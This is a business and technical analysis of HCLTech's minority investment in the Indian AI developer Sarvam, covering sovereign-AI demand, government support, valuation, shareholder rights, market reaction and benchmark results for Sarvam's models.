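The example has limits, however. The interruption lasted 19 days and affected Anthropic's most capable models. Clients that needed those models for difficult programming could not have expected the same work from Sarvam's much smaller ones, and clients with simpler needs could have switched to another supplier or an older model. HCLTech's two-tier design also sends the hardest requests to outside frontier models, so a client that adopted it would lose some capability in a similar interruption. The client's everyday work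 would continue on the small model, which matters to a bank or government office that has to stay open.

### Sarvam's standing with the Indian state

India's government is a customer of Sarvam, a source of its computing power and probably a future shareholder. Much of this relationship runs through the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that funds computing capacity and domestic AI development. In January 2025, the government invited companies to propose models, and Sarvam was among the first to receive support. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) values this financial and computing support at ₹246.72 crore, or about $26 million.

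Some of that support is an investment. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reported that the government would receive 1% to 2% of the company through convertible instruments, which later turn into shares. $26 million is 1.7% of Sarvam's $1.5 billion valuation, which is within that range. Such a small stake would give the government little power over the company, but it would give officials a reason to want Sarvam to succeed.

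Ministers have also praised Sarvam publicly. At the February summit, the home minister, Amit Shah, called it an example of why the future belongs to India, according to PIB. PIB's paper credits the company with "reducing reliance on foreign AI systems". Such endorsements help Sarvam reach potential customers, but they do not commit any department to buy.

Sarvam's work for public bodies includes:

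- **Farmers.** Its voice agents, which are programs that hold spoken conversations, collected information from 17 million farmers for the agriculture ministry. The farmers could answer in their own languages. Sarvam presented this in June as evidence that its products work for very large populations.
- **Identity.** The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs Aadhaar, the national identity system. It uses Sarvam's models to give people spoken feedback when they enrol and to warn of fraud.
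- **Tamil Nadu.** Sarvam is working with the state government and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras on a research park called Digital Sangam, which is to include a 20-megawatt AI data centre.
- **Odisha.** The state government has agreed to develop a larger computing centre with the company.

The UIDAI project comes closest to what supporters of sovereign AI have in mind. According to PIB, the system was designed to work in ten languages on UIDAI's own secure computers. The agency keeps its identity records, Sarvam does not need to see them, and no foreign government can withdraw the models. If other agencies want similar systems, each installation will need engineers to connect the models to old databases and keep them running, which is the kind of work HCLTech does.

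Raghavan was previously chief product manager and biometric architect at UIDAI (Business Today, 2026), which may have helped Sarvam win these projects. HCLTech has bought shares in a company whose founder knows how an important public buyer works. The deal may not give HCLTech access to that buyer, however, since Sarvam won the projects before the deal and can go on selling directly to the state.

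Somewhat reassuringly, the founders told Agarwal that Sarvam would build the underlying platforms while HCLTech developed products for particular industries on top of them. A ministry might then hire HCLTech to deliver a whole system that includes Sarvam's models. This arrangement suits both companies on large projects, because a start-up has few people to spare for installation and support.

### Banks and insurers

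Sarvam's regulated clients give HCLTech a second group of possible buyers. Two of the best known are LIC, India's largest life insurer, which is majority-owned by the government, and SBI Life, a subsidiary of the state-owned State Bank of India. Sarvam also described a campaign of automated calls to support policy renewals for 45 million policyholders of a leading insurer it did not name. A financial technology company uses Sarvam's software to help a sales force of 350,000.

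Kumar expects financial companies to lead AI adoption in India, according to Business Standard's *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade* (2026). These companies have many customers to call and documents to read, and regulators already restrict how they use personal data.

But these projects are better evidence of demand for Indian languages than of demand for sovereignty. An insurer that wants to remind a customer in Marathi about a premium needs a clear voice and a low price per call. It may well like that the model is Indian but not be willing to pay more for it. In his November speech, Raghavan said that almost 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language, and he listed low cost among the conditions for wide adoption.

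A technology specialist at the Indian think tank Artha Global similarly told the Financial Times that Sarvam's focus on inexpensive Indian-language models was sensible because global companies would not build for every Indian language. If he is right, HCLTech gains a useful product for India even if the sovereignty argument proves weak. The product would then face the ordinary risk that a foreign developer improves its models' Hindi or Tamil and cuts prices.

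### HCLTech's sovereign offerings

Before the deal, HCLTech could supply most parts of a sovereign AI system, but not an Indian model. It sold data software that clients could run on their own machines, and it designed and managed private computing systems. Between April and June, it partnered with the software company Red Hat on AI Factory, its service for building clients' AI infrastructure. It also had a contract to help develop a secure chip for an Indian research organisation. Yet sovereign AI was not one of the five growth areas HCLTech named in April.

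By July, HCLTech had a product line called "sovereign AI as a service", on which Vijayakumar said the company had made significant progress during the quarter. He told analysts that the Sarvam investment "meaningfully opens up the Indian sovereign AI market for us", in both industry and government. HCLTech's planned data centres would add computing hardware to the offer.

Since the deal was only two weeks old when the quarter ended, most of that progress must have come from HCLTech's existing work. Sarvam added models for tasks that Indian public bodies and insurers have in large quantities. PIB described three of them in February:

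| Model | What it does | A possible use in an HCLTech project |
|---|---|---|
| Saaras | Turns speech into text in all 22 of India's officially listed languages, including over telephone lines and when speakers mix languages | Recording and sorting calls to a public helpline |
| Bulbul | Reads text aloud in 11 Indian languages | Answering the caller |
| Vision | Reads printed and handwritten documents in 22 or more Indian languages | Digitising land records or insurance claims |

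On those figures, a helpline could understand twice as many languages as it could speak. Sarvam may have narrowed the gap since February. HCLTech would still need to connect the models to a department's records, set rules for when a person must take over, and test the system on local accents and forms. Most of HCLTech's fees would come from this work.

Demand for sovereign AI is a weaker reason to choose Sarvam outside India. A German bank that worries about American suppliers may welcome one from another country, but an Indian model is also foreign to Germany. It gives the bank no legal protection that it couldn't get from a European open-weight model, and the bank has little need for support for 22 Indian languages. Vijayakumar has accepted that the model for such clients "need not be Sarvam", so global demand for private AI could grow quickly without adding much demand for Sarvam's models.

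### The size of the Indian business

India was HCLTech's fastest-growing market in the April to June 2026 quarter. Revenue there rose 16.9% from a year earlier at constant exchange rates, compared with 2.9% in the United States, 0.1% in Europe and 10.8% in the rest of the world. The deal came too late in the quarter to have contributed to this growth.

HCLTech gave the growth rate of its Indian revenue on its July call but not the amount, though the other growth rates limit how large it could be. Total services revenue grew by 3.5%. If the United States brought in half of that revenue and Europe and India brought in all the rest, India's share was at most about 12%, because a larger share would have pushed total growth above 3.5%. The true share is probably well below that, since the fast-growing rest of the world also contributed.

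If India accounted for 5% of HCLTech's revenue, for example, that would be about $168 million for the quarter, and growth of 16.9% would have added $24 million from a year earlier. That would be useful for a company whose other markets are growing slowly, but less than 1% of total quarterly revenue. India would have to grow at this rate for many years to change HCLTech's overall position, unless sovereign AI brought in much larger contracts than it has so far.

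The growth rate shows that Indian clients are spending more with HCLTech, so a better product for them could sell well. But HCLTech was already expanding quickly in India before it owned any part of Sarvam, so the growth rate can also support the argument that it didn't need the investment.

### Small contracts, slow sales and thin margins

Sceptics of the Indian market doubt that its public contracts are worth winning. Government departments often choose the cheapest bidder that meets their technical requirements, and approvals can take a long time. An IT services company may wait months for payment after finishing the work. Government contracts can bring prestige and steady business, but the company can earn less from them than it would if the same engineers worked on a contract in New York.

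Sarvam's revenue gives some support to the worry about size. According to HCLTech's filing, Sarvam had revenue of ₹45.1 crore, or about $4.7 million, from all its public and private customers in the year to March 2026. If all of it had come from the projects for 17 million farmers and 45 million policyholders, it would amount to about ₹7 a person, or less than eight US cents. This is only a rough guide, because Sarvam had other customers and may have earned some of the money for these projects after March. Still, it shows that a project can reach tens of millions of people and produce little revenue.

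Other factors could explain the low figure. Sarvam had revenue of only ₹1.5 crore the year before, and young companies often accept small contracts to prove their products. Kumar told Business Today that he set technical goals, not financial ones. HCLTech might charge much more for a complete system than Sarvam does for a model, since it would also supply the engineers, security and support.

When analysts questioned the economics of HCLTech's data centre plan in July, Vijayakumar said the company would earn its money from high-margin AI services built around the computers. He also said that Indian companies, public bodies and foreign clients were all possible buyers, so the strategy did not rely on government tenders alone. HCLTech has also shown that it will turn down work it considers underpriced.

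Vijayakumar's reply is plausible for banks and insurers, which can pay for reliability and must satisfy regulators. It is less plausible for ministries that buy on price, and HCLTech has published no margins for its Indian public work that would settle the question. To match its usual return, HCLTech would need $240 million a year from the partnership, about fifty times what Sarvam earned from all its customers in the year before the deal. Indian ministries are unlikely to provide most of that soon, so HCLTech also needs private companies and clients abroad, many of whom could get the control they need from another developer's model.

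## The case against the deal: a high price for a small stake

If clients can get the control they want from another developer's model, it is unclear why HCLTech needed to own part of Sarvam. Critics of the deal add that the price was very high for a company with so few sales, and that a tenth of the shares gives HCLTech little say in what Sarvam does. The Reuters columnist Dutta, in *HCLTech bets just enough on India's sovereign AI*, called the deal "timely and shrewd" but thought Sarvam was "not a neat fit", because most of HCLTech's clients are in the United States and Europe. *Zero Shot (Private)*, a podcast from the Indian business publication The Ken, devoted an episode to what HCLTech was buying. Its guests were Abhishek Pathak, an analyst at the broker Motilal Oswal, and Kashyap Kompella of RPA2AI Research. Both saw the deal as a sign that IT services companies were moving beyond applications,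 but they debated the questions it left open.

### 315 times revenue

Sarvam had no revenue in FY24, ₹1.5 crore in FY25 and ₹45.1 crore (not yet audited) in FY26. At June's exchange rate of about ₹94.7 to the dollar, its $1.5 billion valuation was about ₹14,200 crore, or 315 times its FY26 revenue. HCLTech's share of that revenue would be about half a million dollars.

Even without the $300 million of new money, the valuation was about 250 times revenue. Other model developers show how widely such multiples vary:

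| Company | Date | Valuation | Revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | June 2026 | $1.5 billion | $4.76 million (year to March 2026) | 315 |
| Zhipu (China), stock market listing | January 2026 | about $6.6 billion | about $44 million (2024) | about 150 |
| Anthropic (US) | February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion (annualised) | 27 |
| Thinking Machines Lab (US) | July 2025 | $12 billion | No product yet | – |

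The revenue figures are not strictly comparable. Anthropic's is its latest sales rate, annualized, while Sarvam's is for a year that had already ended, a measure that makes a fast-growing company look more expensive. But this difference can explain only part of the gap. To bring its multiple down to Anthropic's, Sarvam would need revenue of about $56 million a year, nearly twelve times what it had.

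HCLTech pays far less relative to revenue when it buys established software. In December 2025 it agreed to buy all of Jaspersoft for about $240 million. Its finance chief expected the business to add $10 million to $15 million of revenue a quarter, which puts the price at four to six times yearly revenue.

The usual defence of such a price is growth, and HCLTech's filing shows that Sarvam's revenue rose thirtyfold in a year. If revenue grew at even two fifths of that pace for another year, it would reach the $56 million. Sarvam also reported in June that use of its conversation platform had doubled in two months and developers' use of its models had tripled in three.

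However, the thirtyfold rise in revenue started from about $160,000, and a few contracts could account for the increase of about $4.6 million. Growth from such a low base is a poor guide to the following year, and heavy use of Sarvam's products had so far brought in little income. Sarvam's revenue since March would be better evidence, but the company has not published it.

Supporters of the deal can cite Infosys's early involvement with OpenAI, but it is weak evidence that Indian companies missed out by being cautious. BasisPoint Insight's *TCS is Best Primed for India Big IT's Next Sovereign-AI Move* says that Infosys, under its former chief executive Vishal Sikka, reportedly committed $1 billion to OpenAI and later reversed the decision. When OpenAI launched in 2015, however, it named Infosys as one of several donors who had together pledged $1 billion, and a donation to what was then a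 non-profit would not have bought shares. OpenAI also became the most successful AI start-up of its generation, so it is not a typical example. An investor who backed a dozen model developers at 300 times revenue would need one or two enormous successes to pay for the failures, and HCLTech has backed only one developer.

The August investors paid the same price per share, which is better support for the valuation. Nvidia's investment is weaker evidence because Nvidia also supplies Sarvam's chips, and Kanchwala described the investment as partly a commercial bet. Glade Brook Capital invested nearly as much, and neither it nor Sarvam has disclosed any such business between them.

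### Why not just sign a contract?

HCLTech works with three much larger model developers and has not disclosed a stake in any of them.

- **Google.** On 22 April 2026, HCLTech (2026) launched a business unit for Gemini Enterprise, Google Cloud's platform for AI agents. By July the two companies also had a joint product for finance departments and a centre in California where clients could try out AI systems.
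- **OpenAI.** HCLTech uses OpenAI's models in its consulting, engineering and cloud work, according to Sharma and Goel (2026), in *Why Sarvam's unicorn round is a test case for India's sovereign AI*. OpenAI has also admitted HCLTech to a programme that gives approved security teams access to more advanced cybersecurity tools.
- **Anthropic.** On 12 October 2026, HCLTech (2026) announced a "Global Premier Partnership" with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

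The Anthropic agreement covers much of what HCLTech might want from a model developer. *HCLTech Sets Up Anthropic Business Unit, Reports $3.3 Billion In Q2 FY27* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that HCLTech will set up a dedicated business unit and build products for particular industries on Claude. Its software division will add Claude to some of its products, including the security tools BigFix and AppScan, and HCLTech will use Claude in AI Force. The companies did not disclose the financial terms.

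Contracts can also secure early access to new models. Dutta suggested that HCLTech's stake in Sarvam might provide such access, as Microsoft's investment in OpenAI did. But Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, will get early access to Claude through a partnership with Anthropic, according to w.media's *TCS partners with Anthropic to drive enterprise AI adoption* (2026). Dutta also noted that Microsoft's deal brought it a huge customer for its cloud business. HCLTech had no comparable cloud business when it invested in Sarvam.

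Vijayakumar's remark that the model "need not be Sarvam" weakens the case for buying shares. He explains the investment by saying that the money puts "true skin in the game". A company can let a partnership agreement lapse without much loss, but it cannot easily sell $150 million of shares in a private start-up. Sarvam therefore has good reason to believe HCLTech will train engineers on Sarvam's models and introduce the start-up to clients.

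The investment commits HCLTech to Sarvam more than the reverse, because Sarvam already has the money and owes HCLTech only what their contracts require. HCLTech's shares don't entitle it to engineers from Sarvam for a client's project, or to a model for a particular industry by a certain date, so it needs a contract for either.

Sarvam's need for money is a stronger reason for HCLTech to have invested. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would develop their next models with or without HCLTech's help, whereas HCLTech supplied nearly two thirds of the money in Sarvam's first close. An order for services could hardly have provided as much, since HCLTech's $150 million is more than thirty times Sarvam's total sales in FY26. By buying shares, HCLTech could fund a large training programme without having to use $150 million of Sarvam's services itself.

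HCLTech could still have started smaller, for example by paying Sarvam $10 million to build models for its first few clients, with an option to buy shares later at the June price. That would have shown whether clients wanted the models before HCLTech risked the other $140 million. Sarvam might have refused, because it was talking to other investors and an option would have given HCLTech much of the upside with little risk. HCLTech did not explain in its filing why it chose a large investment instead.

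The shares also create a conflict of interest. Clients pay HCLTech partly for advice on which technology to use, and it now gains if they choose Sarvam. Vijayakumar's assurance that other models remain available should help reassure clients who worry about this, but the stake brings in less business if HCLTech freely recommends other developers' models.

### What a tenth of the company can secure

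Sarvam owns its models, because a shareholder does not own a company's assets. HCLTech needs a licence to use the models beyond what Sarvam already allows everyone. Some supporters nevertheless describe the investment as if HCLTech had bought the technology. Kunal Khanna, founder of the networking platform Match It Up, told Sharma and Goel that the deal lets HCLTech secure intellectual property "at the deepest layer of the technology stack".

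The shares give HCLTech a vote and a claim on part of Sarvam's value. For most other things it would want, it needs separate terms:

| What HCLTech might want | Do the shares alone secure it? | What would |
|---|---|---|
| A director on Sarvam's board | No | A right to nominate one |
| A veto over a sale or change of strategy | No | A list of decisions that need its consent |
| Early use of unreleased models | No | An access agreement |
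| A stake that doesn't shrink when Sarvam issues shares | Only in part | A right to buy a share of each new issue |
| A ban on sales through rival IT services companies | No | An exclusivity clause |

HCLTech has limited protection against dilution of its stake. Indian law normally requires a company to offer new shares to existing shareholders first, but the company can sell them to chosen investors instead if shareholders pass a special resolution. Sarvam did this in August, and HCLTech could not have blocked it alone.

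That issue cut HCLTech's stake to 9.95%. Under the Companies Act, holders of a tenth of the relevant share capital can call a special meeting of shareholders or complain to a tribunal that those in charge are running the company unfairly. HCLTech may now need an ally to use these rights, depending on whether the preference shares that Sarvam issued in August count as relevant share capital.

About 200 more shares, costing roughly ₹7 crore ($740,000), would have kept HCLTech at 10%. Sarvam may not have offered them. If it did, HCLTech either saw little value in these legal rights or already had better ones by contract.

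ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, got a more visible role than HCLTech when it bought a similar stake in Mistral, a French AI model developer. In September 2025, ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral and announced that its finance chief would join Mistral's strategic committee, which advises the company on its plans. HCLTech has not announced a comparable role at Sarvam.

Rival IT services companies can already download Sarvam's two language models, and no published term stops Sarvam from supplying them with newer ones. Kanchwala reported that at a conference on 30 July, Sarvam also outlined a platform for banks, government departments and start-ups to build their own AI products. HCLTech wants to serve many of the same buyers.

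HCLTech's interests as a Sarvam shareholder differ from its interests as an IT services company. Suppose a bank pays Sarvam $2 million for a model and pays an IT services company $10 million to install it. If a rival wins the installation work, HCLTech misses out on about $1.75 million of operating profit, based on its 17.5% margin. Even if half of Sarvam's fee were profit, HCLTech's tenth of that profit would be only $100,000. HCLTech would therefore prefer to be the only IT services company selling Sarvam's models. Sarvam's founders, who own 38% of Sarvam and have no services business, gain by selling through HCLTech's rivals too.

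A larger stake might not have solved this. If HCLTech controlled Sarvam, rival IT services companies would hesitate to build on Sarvam's models, and so might companies that use those rivals. Sarvam would lose sales, and HCLTech would have paid more for a less valuable company. The government might also find it harder to justify supporting a subsidiary of a large IT company. Rishabh Sagar, who runs the video-editing company CRAON.AI, made a more modest claim for the deal than Khanna did, telling Sharma and Goel that the stake gives HCLTech access to technology and talent, and the ability to influence products. That is plausible for a company's largest new investor, but such influence depends more on goodwill than on votes.

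### How little HCLTech needs to earn

The best answer to most of these objections is that HCLTech can afford to lose the money. It generated $1.98 billion of free cash flow (cash from its business after spending on equipment and other long-lived assets) in the year to June 2026. The Sarvam investment was equal to 7.6% of that, or about four weeks' worth. Dutta, who put HCLTech's market value at $32 billion, thought the stake was "small enough to limit any risk".

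HCLTech has less cash to spare than this suggests, because it pays most of its profit to shareholders. It distributed 93.2% of its net income over the same twelve months. Those dividends would have left about $120 million of its free cash flow, less than the cost of the stake. HCLTech's cash reserves easily covered the difference, but the cash left after dividends could not fund an investment of this size every year.

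A modest amount of new business would justify the investment. If HCLTech wants a return of 15% a year and its Sarvam shares only hold their value, it needs to earn an extra $22.5 million of profit a year from selling services. At HCLTech's April to June operating margin of 17.5%, before restructuring costs, that would take about $129 million of extra revenue a year.

The target rises if Sarvam's shares lose value, because the services must then make up for the lost capital as well. This table assumes that the extra revenue starts in the first year and lasts for five:

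| Value of the shares after five years | Extra profit needed each year | Extra revenue needed each year | Share of HCLTech's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $22.5 million | $129 million | 0.9% |
| $75 million | $33.6 million | $192 million | 1.3% |
| Nothing | $44.7 million | $256 million | 1.7% |

So even if the shares became worthless, less than 2% of HCLTech's revenue would have to come from the partnership. This calculation leaves out tax and the years HCLTech might spend building up to these sales. As before, work HCLTech could have won with another developer's model does not count.

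HCLTech would struggle to find enough business in India alone, so much of the return must come from abroad. Dutta reports that India accounted for just 3% of HCLTech's sales in the year to March 2026, or about $440 million. An extra $129 million would increase that by 29%, on top of existing growth of about 17% a year.

HCLTech could also earn its return from the shares alone. For the stake to grow by 15% a year, it would have to be worth about $302 million after five years. Sarvam will probably issue more shares in that time. If that cuts HCLTech's stake by a quarter, to about 7.5%, Sarvam would need to be worth about $4 billion. At ten times revenue, a more ordinary multiple for a growing software company, Sarvam would need yearly sales of about $400 million, about 85 times what it had in FY26.

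Future funding is a risk because training new models is expensive. Sorabh Bajaj, who directs the Centre for Digital Learning at FLAME University in Pune, told Sharma and Goel that if Sarvam could no longer pay for frontier research, it would be reduced to building simple applications or offering consulting on top of foreign models. HCLTech would then own part of a small company doing work much like its own. If Sarvam raised more money to avoid that, HCLTech might have to either invest more or accept a smaller stake.

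Dutta saw a quicker return in HCLTech's reputation. The investment was "showy enough" to answer critics who said Indian IT companies were spending too little as AI reduced their revenue. Dutta also thought the political benefits were more certain than the commercial ones. These might help HCLTech win a government contract, but shareholders cannot check whether they are worth $150 million. Dutta noted that many people credit the Indian IT industry's success to a lack of government interference. Sarvam depends on government support, so a change of policy could hurt HCLTech's investment.

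### The market's response

Investors welcomed the news. Free Press Journal reported that HCLTech's shares rose 3.42% to ₹1,157.5 in early trading on 16 June, the day after the announcement, and later gave up some of the gain. Business Today's *HCL Tech share price* (2026) reported a rise of 3.8% to ₹1,161.75. The Sensex, an index of 30 large Indian companies, was up 0.29%.

A 3.42% rise in HCLTech's share price added about $1.1 billion to its market value. That is seven times what HCLTech invested and nearly three quarters of Sarvam's value. HCLTech had just paid the going price for its Sarvam shares, so the stake should have added nothing to HCLTech's value. If the deal caused the rise, investors must have expected large profits from the partnership, or taken the deal as a sign that HCLTech had a better plan for AI than they had thought.

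One day's trading is weak evidence for either explanation. If HCLTech's shares typically moved by 1.5% a day, they would rise by 3% or more on about six trading days a year by chance alone. Shares in Indian IT companies also tend to move together on news about AI, which makes the Sensex a poor comparison. In February, shares in HCLTech and its main rivals fell by as much as 6% in two days after Anthropic released tools for legal work, according to Outlook Business. And by 16 June the press had been reporting on HCLTech's plans for weeks, so some investors had probably already bought or sold on those reports.

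Morgan Stanley was cautious about the deal, according to *HCLTech Bets $150M on AI Startup Sarvam*, a secondhand account on the Indian investment site Whalesbook. The bank warned that HCLTech might struggle to carry out its plans and pointed out that this was a minority stake in a young company. The Japanese bank Nomura was more positive and thought the deal could strengthen HCLTech's position in AI and help it build specialised products for its clients.

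Headlines made Nomura's view sound like a stronger endorsement than it was. Telecom Live's *HCLTech shares surge 3%* linked the 43% upside Nomura saw to the deal, with the phrase "after Sarvam AI investment". But Nomura had only kept its buy rating and its target of ₹1,600, which was 43% above the previous close of ₹1,119. If it had thought the deal made HCLTech even 1% more valuable, it could have raised the target by ₹16.

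## Are Sarvam's models good enough for HCLTech's clients?

HCLTech needs Sarvam to offer models that clients will choose over free open-weight ones, or a skill in making models that HCLTech could not easily find elsewhere. Sarvam plausibly offers both in Indian languages. But in English-language technical work, which most of HCLTech's clients buy, Sarvam's models scored well below free rivals of similar size in an outside test in April 2026.

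### How Sarvam built the models

Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B are "mixture of experts" models, which contain many separate groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for any one token. In Sarvam 105B, a routing step picks 8 of 128 experts for each token, and one more expert processes every token. Sarvam AI's model card, *sarvam-105b-fp8*, lists 10.3 billion parameters in use per token, about a tenth of the total. The model therefore needs much less computing per token than an ordinary model of its size, but just as much memory, because the next token may require any of the experts.

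The main specifications come from Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* and from Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), a review by a company that tests AI models:

| | Sarvam 30B | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 32 billion | 106 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 2.4 billion | 10.3 billion |
| Training text | 16 trillion tokens | 12 trillion tokens |
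| Longest input | 65,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 (free to use, change and sell) | Apache 2.0 |
| Hardware | Servers, mid-range GPUs, laptops | Servers |

Sarvam trained each model in three stages. The model first learned to predict the next token in a huge body of code, web pages, mathematics and text in many languages. Sarvam then tuned it on good answers to selected questions. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One of HCLTech's clients could build a private model from an existing one, so it would mostly need the second and third stages.

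Sarvam advertises strong results in all 22 of India's officially listed languages, but it reserved a substantial part of training for the ten most widely spoken. Its current documentation, *Sarvam-105B*, lists only those ten and English.

The computing was cheap by the standards of large AI developers. Faisal (2026) reported in *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* that the government gave Sarvam a 40% discount, worth ₹98.68 crore, on 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs. That is 40% of the ₹246.72 crore PIB gave as the state's support, so PIB's figure was probably the full price of the computing, about $26 million. Sarvam would then have about $16 million to pay. HCLTech's investment is nearly six times the full price.

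### The criticism of Sarvam-M

Sarvam had a poor reputation as a model developer a year before the deal. In May 2025 it released Sarvam-M, a model with about 24 billion parameters that it had tuned from Mistral Small, a French open-weight model. Critics objected, accurately, that a company promising Indian AI had started from a foreign model. Deedy Das, an investor at the American venture firm Menlo Ventures, called the launch embarrassing and noted that the model had only 23 downloads in two days, though downloads over so short a period measure publicity more than quality.

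That objection doesn't apply to the 2026 models, which Sarvam trained from scratch. They also performed better on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. Sarvam-M scored 8, and the new models scored 12 and 18. Sarvam has since withdrawn Sarvam-M from its service for developers.

### Sarvam's results and an outside test

When it released the models' weights, Sarvam compared the larger one with three open-weight models of roughly similar size: GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese developer Z.ai, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. These are Sarvam's own figures, in per cent:

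| Test | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short programming problems) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
| Tau2 (customer service using software tools) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |

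On these figures, Sarvam 105B was about level with its three rivals in knowledge and science, and ahead of them in customer service. It was behind two of them in repairing software, the test in the table closest to the work of HCLTech's engineers.

Artificial Analysis ranked the models very differently in April:

| Model | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 |
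| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 22 |
| Sarvam 105B | 18 |

The smaller Sarvam model did worse against its own rivals. It scored 12, compared with 30 for GLM-4.7-Flash, 28 for Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 and 22 for a Qwen3 model of about the same size.

This is partly because Artificial Analysis used tests missing from Sarvam's comparison. On Terminal-Bench Hard, where a model must complete difficult tasks by typing commands into a computer, Sarvam 105B succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. Running and repairing computer systems is a large part of HCLTech's business, so this is a serious weakness.

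Sarvam 105B also scored −60 on a test of factual knowledge that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and lets a model decline to answer. A model that answered every question would score −60 if it got a fifth of them right. Artificial Analysis found that both Sarvam models tried to answer far more questions than their rivals did. A bank could reduce such errors by giving the model the relevant documents with each question, but it would still want a model that could decline to answer when the documents didn't contain the answer.

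Both sets of results show that Sarvam is relatively strong at agentic tasks. Artificial Analysis scored Sarvam 105B at 25 points on these tasks, ahead of GLM-4.5-Air at 21 and INTELLECT-3 at 20, which is consistent with Sarvam's good score in customer service.

A client could have used gpt-oss-120b, a more capable model than Sarvam 105B that also needs less computing. Artificial Analysis said that all the rivals in its comparison used more parameters per token than Sarvam's models, which would make Sarvam's cheaper to run, but gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion, half as many as Sarvam 105B.

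### The November upgrade

On 22 November 2026 Sarvam released new weights for its larger model as Sarvam-105B-1711. The model's average score on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9, according to 葉 (2026) in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*. On the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna averaged 66.3 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averaged 74.0, Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*.

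These are again Sarvam's internal results, and 葉 notes the model card's warning that nobody has independently checked them in real banks, call centres or government offices. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* describes Flash-Lite as the fastest and most cost-effective model of its generation, so Sarvam is comparing its flagship with a product designed to be cheap.

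Sarvam does best on price in that comparison. It charges ₹10 per million input tokens and ₹25 per million output tokens. With three input tokens for every output token, the average is ₹13.75 per million, or about $0.15, compared with $0.85 for Flash-Lite. Some reports have given $0.15 as the price of output alone, but output costs about $0.26. Sarvam calls its prices introductory and guarantees them only until the end of 2026, so a client planning a three-year project can't rely on them.

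The upgrade also made the model easier to run privately. Sarvam published a compressed 65-gigabyte version that fits on a single Nvidia workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory. An earlier compressed version came with instructions for running it on two GPUs. HCLTech's two-tier design puts a small model inside the client's network, so this change is more useful to it than a few extra points on a benchmark.

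But open-weight rivals have improved too. In November Artificial Analysis scored Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model from the American developer Thinking Machines, at 20. That score can't be compared directly with Sarvam's 18 in April, because *Intelligence Benchmarking* shows that Artificial Analysis has since retired many of its older tests, including Terminal-Bench Hard. A fair comparison would need the new Sarvam model's score on the current index.

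Sarvam rents out competitors' models through its Token Factory. Faisal reports that six of the eight models on offer came from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Pratyush Kumar told critics that renting out other firms' models did not conflict with training Sarvam's own.

In August, before Token Factory, Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) argued that India's AI was also the weakest. It counted two Indian models among 257 on sale worldwide. The November version may have made the claim about weakness out of date.

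### Why Indian languages cost more

A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, builds its list of tokens from common sequences of letters in sample text. If the sample is mostly English, a word like "payment" stays whole, while a Hindi word breaks into several tokens, and the client pays for each one. In the worst case, the tokeniser splits the word into bytes, the units in which computers store text, and each letter of the Hindi script becomes three tokens.

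Engineers measure this by "fertility", the average number of tokens per word. Sarvam designed its tokeniser for all 22 listed languages and reports lower fertility than other open-source tokenisers, especially in less widely used languages such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri.

Suppose an Indian insurer wants summaries of a million customer calls in Hindi. Each transcript has 600 words and each summary 200. If Sarvam's tokeniser needs 2 tokens per word and a rival's needs 4 (both round assumptions), the costs are:

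| Model | Tokens per word | Total tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 2 | 1.6 billion | $0.15 | $240 |
| Rival at Sarvam's price | 4 | 3.2 billion | $0.15 | $480 |
| Rival at Flash-Lite's price | 4 | 3.2 billion | $0.85 | $2,720 |

The most expensive option costs eleven times as much as the cheapest, but the difference is only a quarter of a cent per call. An insurer would pay that for summaries with fewer mistakes. Low token costs are decisive only when usage is very high or the models are equally accurate.

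Speed may matter more than cost. A 30-word spoken reply takes 60 tokens at two tokens per word and 120 at four. At 100 tokens a second, the caller waits up to 0.6 seconds in the first case and 1.2 seconds in the second. Sarvam reports that its 30B model produces three to six times as many tokens per GPU as a comparable Qwen3 model on Nvidia's H100. It says the advantage grows to as much as tenfold in Indian languages once the tokeniser is included. The tokeniser brings little benefit for an English-speaking client, because most tokenisers already handle English well.

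### Indian-language speech and documents

To test its models in Indian languages, Sarvam wrote 110 English prompts and translated them into 22 languages. It wrote each translation in both the native script and the Latin letters that many Indians type in messages, for a total of 4,840 prompts. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won 90% of these comparisons on average, and Sarvam 30B won 89%.

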